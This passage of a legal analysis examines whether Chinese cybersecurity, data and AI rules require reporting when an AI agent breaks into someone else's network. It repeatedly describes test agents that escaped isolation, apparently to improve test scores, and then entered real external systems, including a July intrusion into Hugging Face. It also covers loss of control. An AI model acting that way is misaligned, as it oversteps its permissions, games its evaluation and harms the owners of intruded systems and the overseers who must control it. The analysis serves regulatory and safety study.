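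Woo and Chen, Morgan Lewis, CMS and JETRO all consider general incidents exempt. The structure of Article 4 supports this view, because it sets recipients and deadlines only for relatively major incidents and above. DLA Piper agrees that the Measures do not specify how to report a general incident, but maintains that other laws still require operators to report every incident, including general ones.

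DLA Piper's argument rests on the Measures ranking below laws such as the Cybersecurity Law, whose Article 27 has no severity threshold. Mayer Brown's view that the Measures only standardise procedure also supports this argument. If they only organise an existing duty, it is hard to see how such a low-ranking document could cancel part of it.

The opposing argument is that Article 27 requires operators to report only in accordance with the applicable provisions, which the Measures supply, so an operator has no reporting requirement to comply with where the Measures name no recipient and set no deadline.

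Reading the rules as an exemption is more convincing for an ordinary company with no other reporting rule to follow, because the CAC could hardly punish it for reporting late when no deadline applies. Relying on the exemption is much riskier if the company's sector regulator has its own rules, or if the incident exposed personal information or other data that separate laws protect. The official form also has a box for general incidents, so the CAC expects to receive at least some reports of them.

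### Penalties

Since January 2026, Article 61 of the Cybersecurity Law has set the fines for breaching the law's reporting duty. Xinhua's *网警依法查处2起不履行安全保护义务案* (2026), a police notice from November, quotes the article's first paragraph, which applies to breaches of Article 23 (the general duty to protect a network) and Article 27.

For a first violation without serious consequences, the authorities warn the operator and order it to correct the violation, and they may add a fine of CNY 10,000 to 50,000. If the operator refuses, or if the violation endangers cybersecurity, the fine rises to between CNY 50,000 and 500,000, and the managers and other staff directly responsible face fines of CNY 10,000 to 100,000 each. According to JETRO, violations with serious consequences, such as a massive data leak or critical information infrastructure losing some of its functions, carry maximum fines of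 CNY 10 million for the company and CNY 1 million for an individual.

The old law's penalties were milder. On the Beijing police's scale, an operator that broke the rules without harmful consequences received only an order and a warning, and fines for ordinary operators were capped at CNY 100,000. The new text makes the lowest fine optional, so JETRO's guide overstates the change in saying that every violation now leads to a fine. In one of the November cases, police in Ningde gave a company with weak security management a warning and a deadline to fix the problems.

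Article 10 of the Measures calls for heavier punishment, within the limits of the law, if an operator reports an incident late, fails to report it, reports it falsely or conceals it, and major harm results. Article 11 offers leniency only if the operator took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, effectively reduced the harm and reported on time. The authorities then decide whether to reduce or waive the penalty.

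The amended law also refers to the general rules on administrative penalties. According to JETRO's summary, the authorities do not punish a party under these rules if it can prove it was not at fault. Fault can therefore affect whether anyone is fined for an incident, though not whether the event counts as one.

These provisions may not be enough to get companies to report incidents. DLA Piper warns that a report can lead officials to examine a company's wider compliance, including its network security grading, its transfers of data abroad and whether it obtained people's consent. The firm recommends a careful internal assessment before reporting, despite the short deadline. The risk of wider scrutiny gives operators a reason to grade borderline incidents as general.

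Article 77 of the amended law allows the authorities to pursue organisations and individuals abroad for endangering China's cybersecurity and, if the consequences are serious, to freeze their assets. According to JETRO, the amendment removed a requirement that they had harmed critical information infrastructure. A foreign developer whose agent broke into a Chinese network could be liable under this article, but it does not require the developer to report anything.

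### Enforcement of the reporting duty

Chinese police have punished at least one organisation after it failed to report an incident. The case is one of ten that the Ministry of Public Security published in September 2026, which the Ningbo news site 中国宁波网 reprinted as *公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026). In January 2026, police in Nanchang noticed that a credit centre's messaging platform was sending illegal texts. Criminals had exploited an interface in one of the centre's mini programs to send more than 140,000 gambling messages to over 70,000 phone numbers. The centre had not activated its emergency plan or reported to the authorities as required, and the police penalised both the centre and the manager in charge.

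The case is relevant to the dispute over general incidents. The police notice mentions no outage, data leak or financial loss, and the number of recipients is below the annex's figure of 100,000 people without essential services. By those measures the incident looks general, yet the police counted the missing report against the centre. However, they may have classified the incident as relatively major under the clause on social order. The notice does not give the incident's level, the amount of the penalty or how much of it was for the missing report, and it does not mention the 2025 Measures.

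In at least four of the other cases, outsiders had taken over a system or data had leaked, and the police listed weak security or poor management without mentioning a failure to report. One of these operators, in Wuhu, had a router controlled by malicious software. Because the operator dealt with the problem quickly and there were no serious consequences, the police only ordered it to make corrections.

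The ministry counted 38,000 administrative cases in 2026 over failures to protect networks, data or personal information. It did not count reporting failures separately, so it is unclear how often the police pursue cases like the one in Nanchang. None of the cases in these notices concerns an operator that reported after the one-, two- or four-hour deadline.

The police also punish victims for the weaknesses that let an intruder in. Their October notice describes a company in Quanzhou that connected its telephone system to the internet for a test and left it online afterwards. An attacker took control of the system and used it to make illegal calls. The police found the intrusion themselves after noticing unusual traffic. They penalised the company under the Cybersecurity Law and opened a separate case on the attack.

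## Chinese duties to report data breaches and software flaws

An intrusion below the "relatively major" level may still be reportable under other Chinese rules. Conventus Law's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures In China* (2025) notes that the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law each impose a separate reporting duty. Companies that provide network products must also report flaws in them, even those no one has exploited.

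The table applies the four tests to the main duties. "The Regulations" are the State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2025.

| Duty | Who reports | What they report | Minimum severity | Deadline and recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 57 | Whoever decides why and how to process the information | An actual or possible leak, alteration or loss | None | No fixed hours; the authorities and usually the people affected |
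| Data Security Law, Article 29 | Anyone who processes data | A data security incident | None | Promptly; users and the authorities |
| The Regulations, Article 11 | Network data processors | A network data security incident | None for the authorities; harm to someone's rights for those affected | No fixed hours |
| The Regulations, Article 10 | Network data processors that provide network products or services | Security defects, vulnerabilities and similar risks | None, but the 24-hour limit needs a danger to national security or the public interest | Promptly, or within 24 hours; users and the authorities |
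| 2021 vulnerability rules | Providers of network products | A vulnerability in their own product | None | 2 days; MIIT |
| Central bank rules of August 2025 | Institutions that the central bank approves or recognises | A cybersecurity incident | Relatively major, with one exception | 1 hour, then 24 hours; the central bank |

### Leaks of personal information

Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies even to a leak of one customer's record, whereas the corresponding threshold in the 2025 Measures is a million people. The organisation must take remedial measures immediately and notify the authorities and the people affected. The notice must cover the kinds of information involved, the cause, the possible harm, the remedies and a contact.

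The duty also applies when a leak may have happened. Article 44 of the Cybersecurity Law similarly covers a leak, damage or loss that "occurs or may have occurred", as translated in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. After an intrusion by an AI agent, the operator of the breached network often cannot tell what the agent read. If the agent had access to a customer database for several hours and the logs do not show whether it copied anything, the operator already has a possible leak to report.

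The operator need not tell individuals about a leak if its measures effectively prevent harm. It must still notify the authorities, which can order it to tell the individuals if the authorities think harm is possible. Suppose an agent copied customer records, and the agent's developer then confirmed that the only copy was in its test logs and that it had deleted that copy. The operator could argue that it had averted the harm. Hugging Face could not have made that argument on 16 July, when it did not know who held its data.

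### Other data incidents

Article 29 of the Data Security Law covers all data, including business records that do not identify anyone. When an incident occurs, the organisation must deal with it immediately, then promptly inform users and report to the authorities as the applicable provisions require. If the organisation finds only a weakness in its data security, it must fix it, but the article does not require a report.

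Article 11 of the Regulations adds that if an incident harms the lawful rights of a person or an organisation, the processor must promptly tell those affected what happened, what harm resulted and what it has done about it. It can do so by phone, text message, email or public announcement. For example, a cloud provider would have to tell a business customer if an AI agent copied the customer's confidential file and the copying harmed the customer's rights. The processor need not notify those affected where another law or State Council regulation provides an exemption. If it finds signs of a crime while handling the incident, it must also report them to the police or the state security authorities.

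Article 11 sets no deadline in hours for reporting to the authorities, and the Regulations do not define a network data security incident. Sector rules fill in some of the detail. MIIT's emergency plan, in force since November 2024, requires companies in its sectors to report data incidents immediately if they judge them relatively major or worse, and leaves them to handle general incidents themselves. Its thresholds differ from those in the 2025 Measures. A leak of 100,000 people's sensitive personal information is relatively major under the plan, but a direct financial loss qualifies only at CNY 50 million or more, ten times the figure in the Measures.

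The plan also requires a company to report before any harm occurs if it believes a relatively major data incident may be coming. A manufacturer that noticed an agent testing stolen passwords against its main design database could therefore have to report the attempt, even though an unsuccessful attempt is not an incident under the 2025 Measures.

These duties fall mainly on the victim operator. The Regulations define a network data processor as a person or organisation that independently decides the purpose and method of processing. A developer fits that definition for data it chooses to handle, but much less clearly for files its agent took from a stranger's server, since nobody at the developer decided to collect them. The developer could therefore argue that it has no data incident of its own to report, even while the files are stored on its machines. But once employees discover the files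 and decide to keep, study or delete them, the developer is arguably making its own decisions about the data. That would make it responsible for handling the files properly from then on, but would not clearly oblige it to report the original intrusion.

### Banks and payment companies

Financial institutions face shorter deadlines and lower thresholds. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, has its own incident reporting rules, in force since 1 August 2025. MLex's *China starts new cybersecurity reporting measures for financial institutions* (2025) reports that they cover business areas such as payments and clearing, the interbank market and credit reporting. Clifford Chance's *The People's Bank of China Data and Cyber Security Measures* (2025) explains that they apply only to institutions the central bank has approved or recognised. If an AI agent broke into a bank, the bank would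 have a duty under these rules, but the agent's developer normally would not.

An incident is relatively major under these rules if it affects 100,000 people or 5,000 organisations, according to a comparison by Han Kun. A leak of 50,000 items of personal information, or 500 items of credit or property information, also qualifies. The institution must send a brief report within one hour and a full one within 24 hours. For a major or especially major incident, it must then send an update at least every two hours until its response ends. A final report is due within 10 working days of the end of the response. An institution that needs longer must send a preliminary version by that deadline and commit to a date for the final one, normally within 40 working days of the end of the response.

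Clifford Chance counts the one-hour reporting limit from when the incident occurs. Read literally, this would make a bank late if an agent had been in its network for an hour before anyone noticed. Han Kun gives the same limit without saying when it starts. A bank need not immediately report a general incident unless it attracts significant public or media attention, in which case the bank follows the steps for relatively major incidents. An intrusion caused by an agent could plausibly attract that attention, because the cause may be newsworthy even when the damage is small.

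The National Financial Regulatory Administration, which supervises banks and insurers, has separate data security rules from December 2024. According to Han Kun, these require a first report within two hours for data security incidents at every level. If an agent copied 600 customers' credit records from a bank and did nothing else, the bank would have to report to the central bank within one hour and to the banking regulator within two. Under the 2025 Measures, the same event would probably be a general incident with no reporting deadline.

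A draft that the banking regulator published in July 2026 would go further by treating unauthorised access as serious in itself. According to Han Kun's summary, an incident is major if an intruder gains access rights to an important information system outside critical infrastructure. An AI agent that obtained administrator control of such a system would therefore cause a major incident even if it damaged nothing. The draft would also require banks and insurers to report threat intelligence immediately if it might concern other financial institutions. The comment period ended on 10 August 2026.

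A second draft from that month, by the central bank and three other financial regulators, would set basic cybersecurity requirements for the whole financial sector. Han Kun describes it as a common minimum that would apply alongside existing sector rules.

### Flaws in network products

Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law requires providers of network products and services that discover "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" to take remedial measures immediately, then promptly inform users and report to the authorities. Article 10 of the Regulations repeats this duty for network data processors and adds the 24-hour limit. The natural reading is that the 24 hours start when the provider discovers the risk, though the article does not separately state when they start.

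In CSET's translation, Article 62 of the amended law sets the same fines for a provider that fails to fix or report a flaw as for an operator that fails to report an incident. However, a provider's first violation brings only an order and a warning if it has no harmful consequences.

A separate set of rules covers software vulnerabilities in more detail. MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued them jointly on 12 July 2021 (Duan and Xie, 2021), and they took effect that September. *Cybersecurity 2026* lists them as part of the current framework (Yin, Deng et al., 2026). A provider that finds or learns of a vulnerability in its product must immediately verify it, assess the danger and arrange a fix. The provider has two days to report it to MIIT's information-sharing platform. If the flaw is in another company's component, the provider must also notify that company immediately.

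Network operators have lighter duties. Han Kun's table of the rules lists a duty to verify and repair vulnerabilities in their own systems, but no duty to report them to MIIT. In *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) read the rules more broadly and believe that companies must also report flaws in products they use. They cite regulators' suspension of Alibaba Cloud for failing to report a flaw in Log4j, widely used software that Alibaba did not make. The case suggests that officials expect more than the duties in Han Kun's table, at least from large technology companies.

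The disagreement matters because agents can find new flaws while breaking in, so a developer that reads its agent's logs may learn of a vulnerability in somebody else's product. Han Kun reads the rules as only encouraging the developer to tell the product's provider and the authorities. Once the provider knows of the flaw, it has two days to report it. Its report would concern the software, and Han Kun's summary mentions no requirement to say that an AI agent found the flaw.

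### Limits on sharing undisclosed flaws abroad

People and organisations that find, collect or publish vulnerabilities may not give undisclosed ones to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. For example, a Chinese security company that found an unknown flaw in an American server program while investigating an AI agent's intrusion could tell the program's maker. It could not tell other foreign parties, such as another victim of the agent, a research group or the agent's developer.

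The rules also restrict the publication of flaws. Finders must normally wait until the provider offers a fix, and must publish a fix or precautions together with the flaw. If they think they need to publish earlier, they must consult the provider and report to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which arrange an assessment before publication. Finders may never publish details of vulnerabilities in systems that an operator is using.

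Chinese government agencies share information more freely with each other. According to Cary and Del Rosso, MIIT passes vulnerability reports to CNCERT and the police ministry under Article 7 of the rules. CNCERT's partners with access to such reports include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Cary and Del Rosso conclude that the system can supply vulnerabilities to Chinese hacking operations. They have fairly direct evidence of who has access, but less evidence of how the recipients use individual reports. The possibility that a report could be used for hacking still gives foreign companies a reason to be wary of reporting an unfixed flaw.

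### Whether a tendency to intrude is a product flaw

If an agent's tendency to break into other systems counts as a flaw, its provider could have to report it even when no victim has noticed anything. None of these rules explicitly covers whether it counts, so the answer depends on their wording.

The argument for reporting rests on the broad wording of Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law and Article 10 of the Regulations. Both list "security defects" alongside vulnerabilities, which suggests that a defect need not be a vulnerability, and both also cover other risks. Article 27 of the law counts network intrusions among "security risks", so a product prone to intruding arguably carries such a risk. The 24-hour duty also concerns national security and the public interest, so a danger to outsiders fits its purpose as well as a danger to the product's own users.

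However, a vulnerability usually means a flaw in code that attackers can exploit, which is how Cary and Del Rosso define it. When an agent breaks in on its own, no attacker is exploiting it, and its behaviour comes from training rather than a faulty line of code. Article 27 lists vulnerabilities and intrusions separately. In China Law Library's translation, the 2025 Measures also list cyberattacks and "technical vulnerabilities in hardware or software components" as different causes of an incident.

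Article 18 of the Regulations seems to treat such intrusions as misconduct by whoever uses the tool. Network data processors that use automated tools to access or collect data must assess the effect on network services and must not enter others' networks illegally. An AI agent fits the phrase "automated tools" well, so the article is one of the closest matches in binding Chinese law to an intrusion caused by an agent. A processor that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined up to CNY 1 million and may lose its business licence. But the article contains no duty to report, and one could infer that the drafters did not think of intrusive tools as defective products.

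The case for reporting is therefore weak under the 2021 rules, which deal only with vulnerabilities in hardware and software products. It is much stronger under Articles 24 and 10, which also cover services and have the open-ended wording. A developer that knew its commercial agent repeatedly entered hospital networks without instructions would struggle to argue that this was not at least an "other risk". A single episode in thousands of runs would be harder to classify, because the developer might not yet know whether the behavior was likely to recur or was specific to one task.

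Some related weaknesses fit the definition of a vulnerability much better because attackers can exploit them. One is a weakness that lets outsiders hijack an agent with planted instructions. Another is a software flaw that lets an agent escape from its test environment. A provider could have to report either within two days but have no clear duty to report that the agent tends to break into other systems.

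Classifying the tendency as a vulnerability would also subject researchers to the limits on publication and foreign sharing, so a Chinese laboratory that found the behaviour in another company's agent could not freely warn foreign safety researchers. Waiting for a fix could delay publication for a long time, since retraining a model may reduce a tendency without removing it.

Even on the broad reading, the product duties would not cover many agents under test, because they apply to products and services that a company provides. Most of the agents in the July intrusion ran on an unreleased research model. For the few that ran on a public model, OpenAI could have argued that the version it sold to customers, with its safeguards on, did not have the defect.

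## Chinese rules and standards on generative AI and agents

China's general reporting rules cover AI agents only through broad wording. Chinese authorities have issued many texts specifically about AI since 2023, but none of the main ones clearly requires a developer to report that its agent broke into someone else's system. The texts that describe such an intrusion most accurately do not bind companies, and the binding rule on AI services concerns harmful content and misuse by customers.

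| Text | Does it bind companies? | The closest it comes to an agent-caused intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | Yes | Providers must report illegal content and illegal use by users |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (in force since January 2026) | It gives tasks only to the state | The state is to improve AI risk monitoring and safety oversight |
| Basic requirements for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025 | Only where a binding text or a contract adopts it | Providers plan for security emergencies |
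| Emergency response guide for generative AI services (September 2025) | No | Providers report serious incidents, including cyberattacks |
| Warnings about the agent OpenClaw (from February 2026) | No | The agent may carry out unauthorised operations |
| Guideline on AI agents (May 2026) | No | It sets policy for agents in general |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | No | Agents may attack outside systems on their own |

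### The 2023 rules on generative AI services

The CAC and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures in July 2023, effective that August. Article 14 requires providers to report in two situations. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, delete it, correct the model (for example by further training) and report to the authorities. A provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity through the service must restrict or end that user's access, keep records and report.

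The duty to report users applies only when a person does something illegal. A provider would have to report a customer who told an agent to break into a payroll system. But if the agent broke in while doing a harmless task, no user would have misused the service, and the provider could argue that it had nothing to report.

The duty concerning content could be read slightly more easily to cover intrusions by agents. Agents act by generating text, including the commands they run, so a regulator could argue that a command that breaks into a server is illegal content. However, the measures that Article 14 requires, such as deleting the content and stopping its transmission, suit a banned image much better than a command that has already run, so a provider that wanted to avoid reporting would have a good argument against this reading.

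The Interim Measures do not cover internal tests. Article 2 limits the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, and excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service to that public. A company testing an unreleased model has no public users and is not yet acting as a provider, so Article 14 does not apply to the test.

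This exclusion was deliberate. The newsletter AI Safety in China, from the social enterprise Concordia AI, describes an article in *Science* by Chinese legal scholars and industry experts, including the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws. They argue that China has helped innovation by regulating AI service providers and exempting scientific research, but suggest a more cautious approach to the most advanced models.

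The exemption is important for agent-caused intrusions because developers often remove safeguards during tests to measure what a model can do. If a Chinese developer had run OpenAI's July test, which mostly used an unreleased research model, the Interim Measures would not have required it to report anything, regardless of the damage. The developer might still have had duties under the general cybersecurity and data laws.

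Even for public services, the authorities have been concerned mainly with the content that models generate. The Interim Measures require providers of services that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) finds that China's AI safety rules mainly target harmful content and security problems and focus less on preventing catastrophes.

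Police inspections suggest that companies have followed the same priorities. The Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau checked registered AI models and services in 2026 and reported the results in a notice that National Business Daily carried on 6 December. It found that most operators had concentrated their protective resources on preventing models from producing unacceptable content, and lacked verifiable control over how outputs and data were used.

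The bureau told companies to keep records that trace where data came from and explain how they used it. It also warned that if a company cannot prove it carried out a safety policy, that policy may count as evidence of poor management. Such records could help an investigator reconstruct what an agent did. However, the notice does not mention incident reporting, and the inspections it describes covered registered services, so they would not include a research model that was never released to the public.

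### Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law

The amended Cybersecurity Law outranks the Interim Measures, but its new article on AI, Article 20, places no duty on companies. It commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improving ethics rules, strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight, and using AI in cybersecurity management. AI Safety in China notes that the article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, which sets out actions for the state.

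The article could still matter to a future rule. A new duty would need a basis in higher law, and the CAC might cite the state's task of strengthening AI risk monitoring. Whether such a general sentence would be enough is debatable. Article 27 would be the safer basis because it already requires operators to report incidents.

### TC260's emergency response guide

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, issued a guide in September 2025 on handling security incidents in generative AI services. The guide comes closer than the Interim Measures to an incident reporting system designed for AI. It helps implement those Measures and, like them, is aimed at companies that provide AI services.

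AI Safety in China describes three types of incident in the guide. Content security incidents involve harmful or illegal output, such as an AI system sharing hacking or data theft techniques. Data security incidents include leaks, tampering and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. Cyberattacks include tampering with a model and overloading a service so that it stops working.

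Other descriptions list ten categories. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) gives content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks as examples, so the newsletter's three are probably the ones most relevant to AI. Zhang and colleagues trace the categories to GB/T 20986-2023, which the CAC also used for the severity annex to the 2025 Measures. A company could therefore use similar categories under both texts.

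The guide sorts incidents into four levels based on the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses and the harm to society. The highest level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and the next includes mass leaks of sensitive personal data. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, providers report incidents at Level 3 and above immediately and handle Level 4 through routine reporting.

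Level 3 corresponds to "relatively major", the lowest level with binding deadlines under the 2025 Measures. Han Kun lists a separate 24-hour deadline for telling the local police about crimes such as illegally entering a computer system.

The guide's main weakness for agent-caused intrusions is that most of its examples treat the AI service as the target. If a public coding assistant broke into a software supplier's server to fetch a missing file, the assistant's own service would keep running, nobody would have tampered with its model, and its provider would have lost no data. Zhang and colleagues list AI-generated cyberattacks among the incidents the guide covers, so the provider could not safely assume that the guide excluded the intrusion. But with no outage and little visible harm to society, the provider could easily classify it as Level 4.

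According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the guide mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and does not address loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. AI Safety in China predicts that the guide's procedures and reporting channels will be useful for more extreme risks later.

The guide's recommendation that providers monitor a model's inputs, outputs and traffic in real time, with automatic alerts, could already help with agents. A provider that did so would probably discover an intrusion sooner. Under the 2025 Measures, an operator's reporting period begins when it becomes aware of an incident, so monitoring could make the period begin earlier for a company that would otherwise have learned of the intrusion from the victim.

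The newsletter describes the guide as "requiring companies to notify regulators of significant incidents", which is too strong for a practice guide. In the foreword to a January 2026 draft guide on AI applications, TC260 describes practice guides as technical documents that publicise standards and offer practical guidance.

A national standard on generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, has somewhat more weight because companies' pre-release assessments draw on it. It covers 31 risks, and Zhang and colleagues note that it tells providers to plan for security emergencies. A February 2024 version also told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, such as AI systems copying themselves or writing malware. The assessments under the 2025 standard focus on content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), an English translation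 of the standard, questions in its introduction how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release models.

### The OpenClaw warnings

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026 and drew officials' attention to agents. Its users install and run it themselves, so they usually hold its logs rather than the developer. Warnings about it were therefore addressed largely to the people deploying it.

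| Issuer | Date in 2026 | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| MIIT's vulnerability database | 5 February | Security risks in certain versions; unauthorised operations |
| CNCERT | Mid-March | Planted instructions, misread requests, malicious plugins and known software flaws |
| Ministry of State Security | About a week after CNCERT | The spread of misinformation |

The dates come from a later issue of AI Safety in China. In the database's warning, which Zhang and colleagues quote, MIIT attributed the danger partly to the agent's continuous operation and "autonomous decision-making". This is notable in a database for software vulnerabilities, because it is unclear whether a tendency to break into other systems counts as a product flaw. But MIIT attributed unauthorised operations to misleading instructions, configuration defects or a malicious takeover. In the July intrusion, the agents had a legitimate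 task and no outsider had taken them over.

CNCERT's example was closer to an agent acting on its own. It warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand a user's instructions and delete emails or "core production data". If the loss was serious enough, this could be a reportable incident even though nobody had attacked the system, because the 2025 Measures do not require intent. The organisation harmed by this kind of accident runs the agent and knows what it was running, whereas the victim of an outside intrusion may not know that an agent was involved.

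Regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. TC260 drafted a practice guide on installing, configuring, using and removing it. The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed association, told organisations to monitor for abnormal behaviour and to "shut down, handle, trace, and rectify any risks" as soon as they found them. These four steps are internal and don't include notifying the authorities or the owner of any other system the agent may have entered.

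### The guideline on agents and the standards to come

Some commentary treats the May 2026 guideline on AI agents as having more force than policy opinions have. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao presents texts on agents (probably this guideline), AI ethics and AI systems that imitate people as three regulatory developments of July 2026. She sees a shift towards "more detailed, operational and risk-based rules".

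Policy may well be moving in that direction, since Zhao also notes that the earlier rules gave only limited guidance on agents. But opinions do not become enforceable against companies on a set date.

Detailed expectations are more likely to come from technical standards. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026, and in April it named agent safety as one of its priorities for the year. According to AI Safety in China, drafting had already begun on a national standard for agent security frameworks and an industry standard for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools.

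The group's vice-chairs include people from CNCERT and from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Both organisations belong to the system that handles incident reports, so the people writing standards for agents should know what investigators need from a report. They could, for example, write a standard that asks developers to preserve an agent's instructions and the record of its steps.

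### AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face intrusion. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 wrote the framework with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. The framework is a general guide to AI risks and how to manage them, with a separate appendix on managing the risks of agents.

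TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contains the clearest official Chinese description of an agent-caused intrusion. In a passage on models that deviate from expected behaviour, it warns that a model may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation in order to complete a task. An accompanying box, based on industry reports, describes models that broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and then entered real external systems. The box does not name OpenAI or Hugging Face, but its description fits the July case closely.

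In the framework's cybersecurity section, TC260 also describes how an agent pursuing a legitimate goal may break the rules, decide on its own to attack, and carry out the attack without help. TC260 distinguishes this from the spread of hacking ability, where AI makes it easier for people to launch attacks. The reporting rules largely lack this distinction between an intrusion nobody ordered and one in which a criminal uses an agent as a tool.

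According to the framework, autonomous attacks could in severe cases cause widespread 网络安全事件 ("cybersecurity incidents") without warning. The 2025 Measures use the same Chinese term for the events that operators must report. This supports the view that an intrusion can be a cybersecurity incident even when no person is behind it. A standards committee cannot settle how the CAC's rule applies. But the CAC guided the framework's drafting, so its officials would find it awkward to argue later that the term does not cover such an attack.

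Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, added the prevention of loss of control as a principle. Version 3.0 goes further, naming agents whose behaviour escapes control as a prominent risk and calling for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. It also warns that if limits on a model's behaviour, sandbox isolation and real-time monitoring are inadequate, abnormal reasoning by the model or a bypassed safety mechanism may lead directly to real operations. OpenAI's account of the July case includes weaknesses in all three areas.

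央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that companies should improve internal management and emergency handling so that they can discover, locate and deal with problems, and should build safety into every stage from design to retirement. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told the broadcaster that industry bodies could pass information about incidents to users and security companies. If a developer had told the industry body about a similar case, that information would help a possible victim recognise an agent in its network.

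In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee AI products and companies. Its most likely legal effect is on questions of fault. After September 2026, a Chinese developer whose agent escaped from a poorly isolated test would struggle to argue that the escape was unforeseeable. However, the framework cannot by itself oblige the developer to report the escape.

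### Draft AI laws and voluntary commitments

China has no general AI law that could fill the gap. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included AI legislation, and two groups of legal scholars have published proposals for what such a law should contain. According to AI Safety in China, it is unclear whether or when a comprehensive law will appear.

Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have drafted several versions of a Model AI Law. Version 1.1, from 2023, would require providers to assess the risks of their models before and during deployment and to have a system for managing them. In early 2026 the group outlined ten changes for version 4.0. One would require developers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products are built) to monitor and assess risks and take technical measures against crises caused by loss of control.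 Another would extend these requirements to agents.

As the newsletter describes it, that outline covers monitoring, early warning and emergency response but does not include a specific duty to report incidents. The scholars had not released the full text at the time, and a reporting duty would fit under emergency response. The other group, based at the China University of Political Science and Law, has called for risk warnings, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. These are topics for a future law and not yet draft duties with deadlines and recipients.

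Seventeen Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. They agreed to test models before release and throughout their use, and to manage vulnerabilities and other risks. Thirteen companies signed separate commitments on agent safety in February 2026.

Chinese developers have a weaker record on disclosure. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations. They also note that three Chinese companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks and none had done so, although several non-Chinese signatories had also broken this promise. A company that does not publish the results of planned tests seems unlikely to disclose an embarrassing intrusion voluntarily.

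### A proposal to use China's emergency response system

Zhang and colleagues propose building on the system China already uses for earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 also listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and in April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

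The Emergency Response Law divides emergency response into four phases: prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery. The main proposal concerns the first two. Developers would adopt a frontier safety policy that names dangerous levels of capability and commits the company to specific safeguards if its model reaches them. They would then test their models regularly against those levels. For instance, a developer might decide in advance that a model able to break into well-defended networks must run only in a tightly isolated environment.

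Zhang and colleagues suggest making such a policy, along with tests for catastrophic risks, a condition of registering a model, which would use an existing approval process. However, the registry controls access to the public market, so a developer could test an unreleased research model for months before having to meet either condition. They also suggest writing the duty into a future AI law, which could cover developers from the start of their research. That would have prevented a Chinese version of the July test from falling outside the rules merely because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

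Several of the paper's other suggestions relate more directly to reporting. Developers and the authorities would set up dedicated channels for disclosing incidents, and companies would report incidents and risks to regulators, the public or both during the response phase. Cloud companies would watch for AI systems copying themselves across their machines. After an incident, the developer would hold a "blameless postmortem", an investigation meant to find out what went wrong without punishing staff for honest answers.

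The blameless approach would be hard to combine with current Chinese practice, in which a report can expose a company and its managers to fines for weak security. Engineers who expected such fines would have good reason to say little about how an agent escaped. The 2025 Measures allow some leniency, but this is far less than a promise not to use the report against them.

The proposal is also aimed at much larger events than the Hugging Face intrusion. The paper defines a catastrophe as an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. An intrusion that copied a few datasets would be far below that level, even if it revealed an ability that could cause a catastrophe later. The paper acknowledges that safety policies work best for risks that developers can anticipate and measure, and that companies auditing themselves may under-report. In the July case, OpenAI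 was already measuring its models' hacking ability when the agents left the test.

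## Whether an agent-caused intrusion must be reported in China

A Chinese company has the same reporting duties when an AI agent breaks into its network as it has after any other intrusion. Whether the agent's developer must also report is much less clear. The better reading of the 2025 Measures is that the developer usually does not have to, but the wording can be read otherwise, and the CAC does not appear to have explained how it would apply the Measures to agents.

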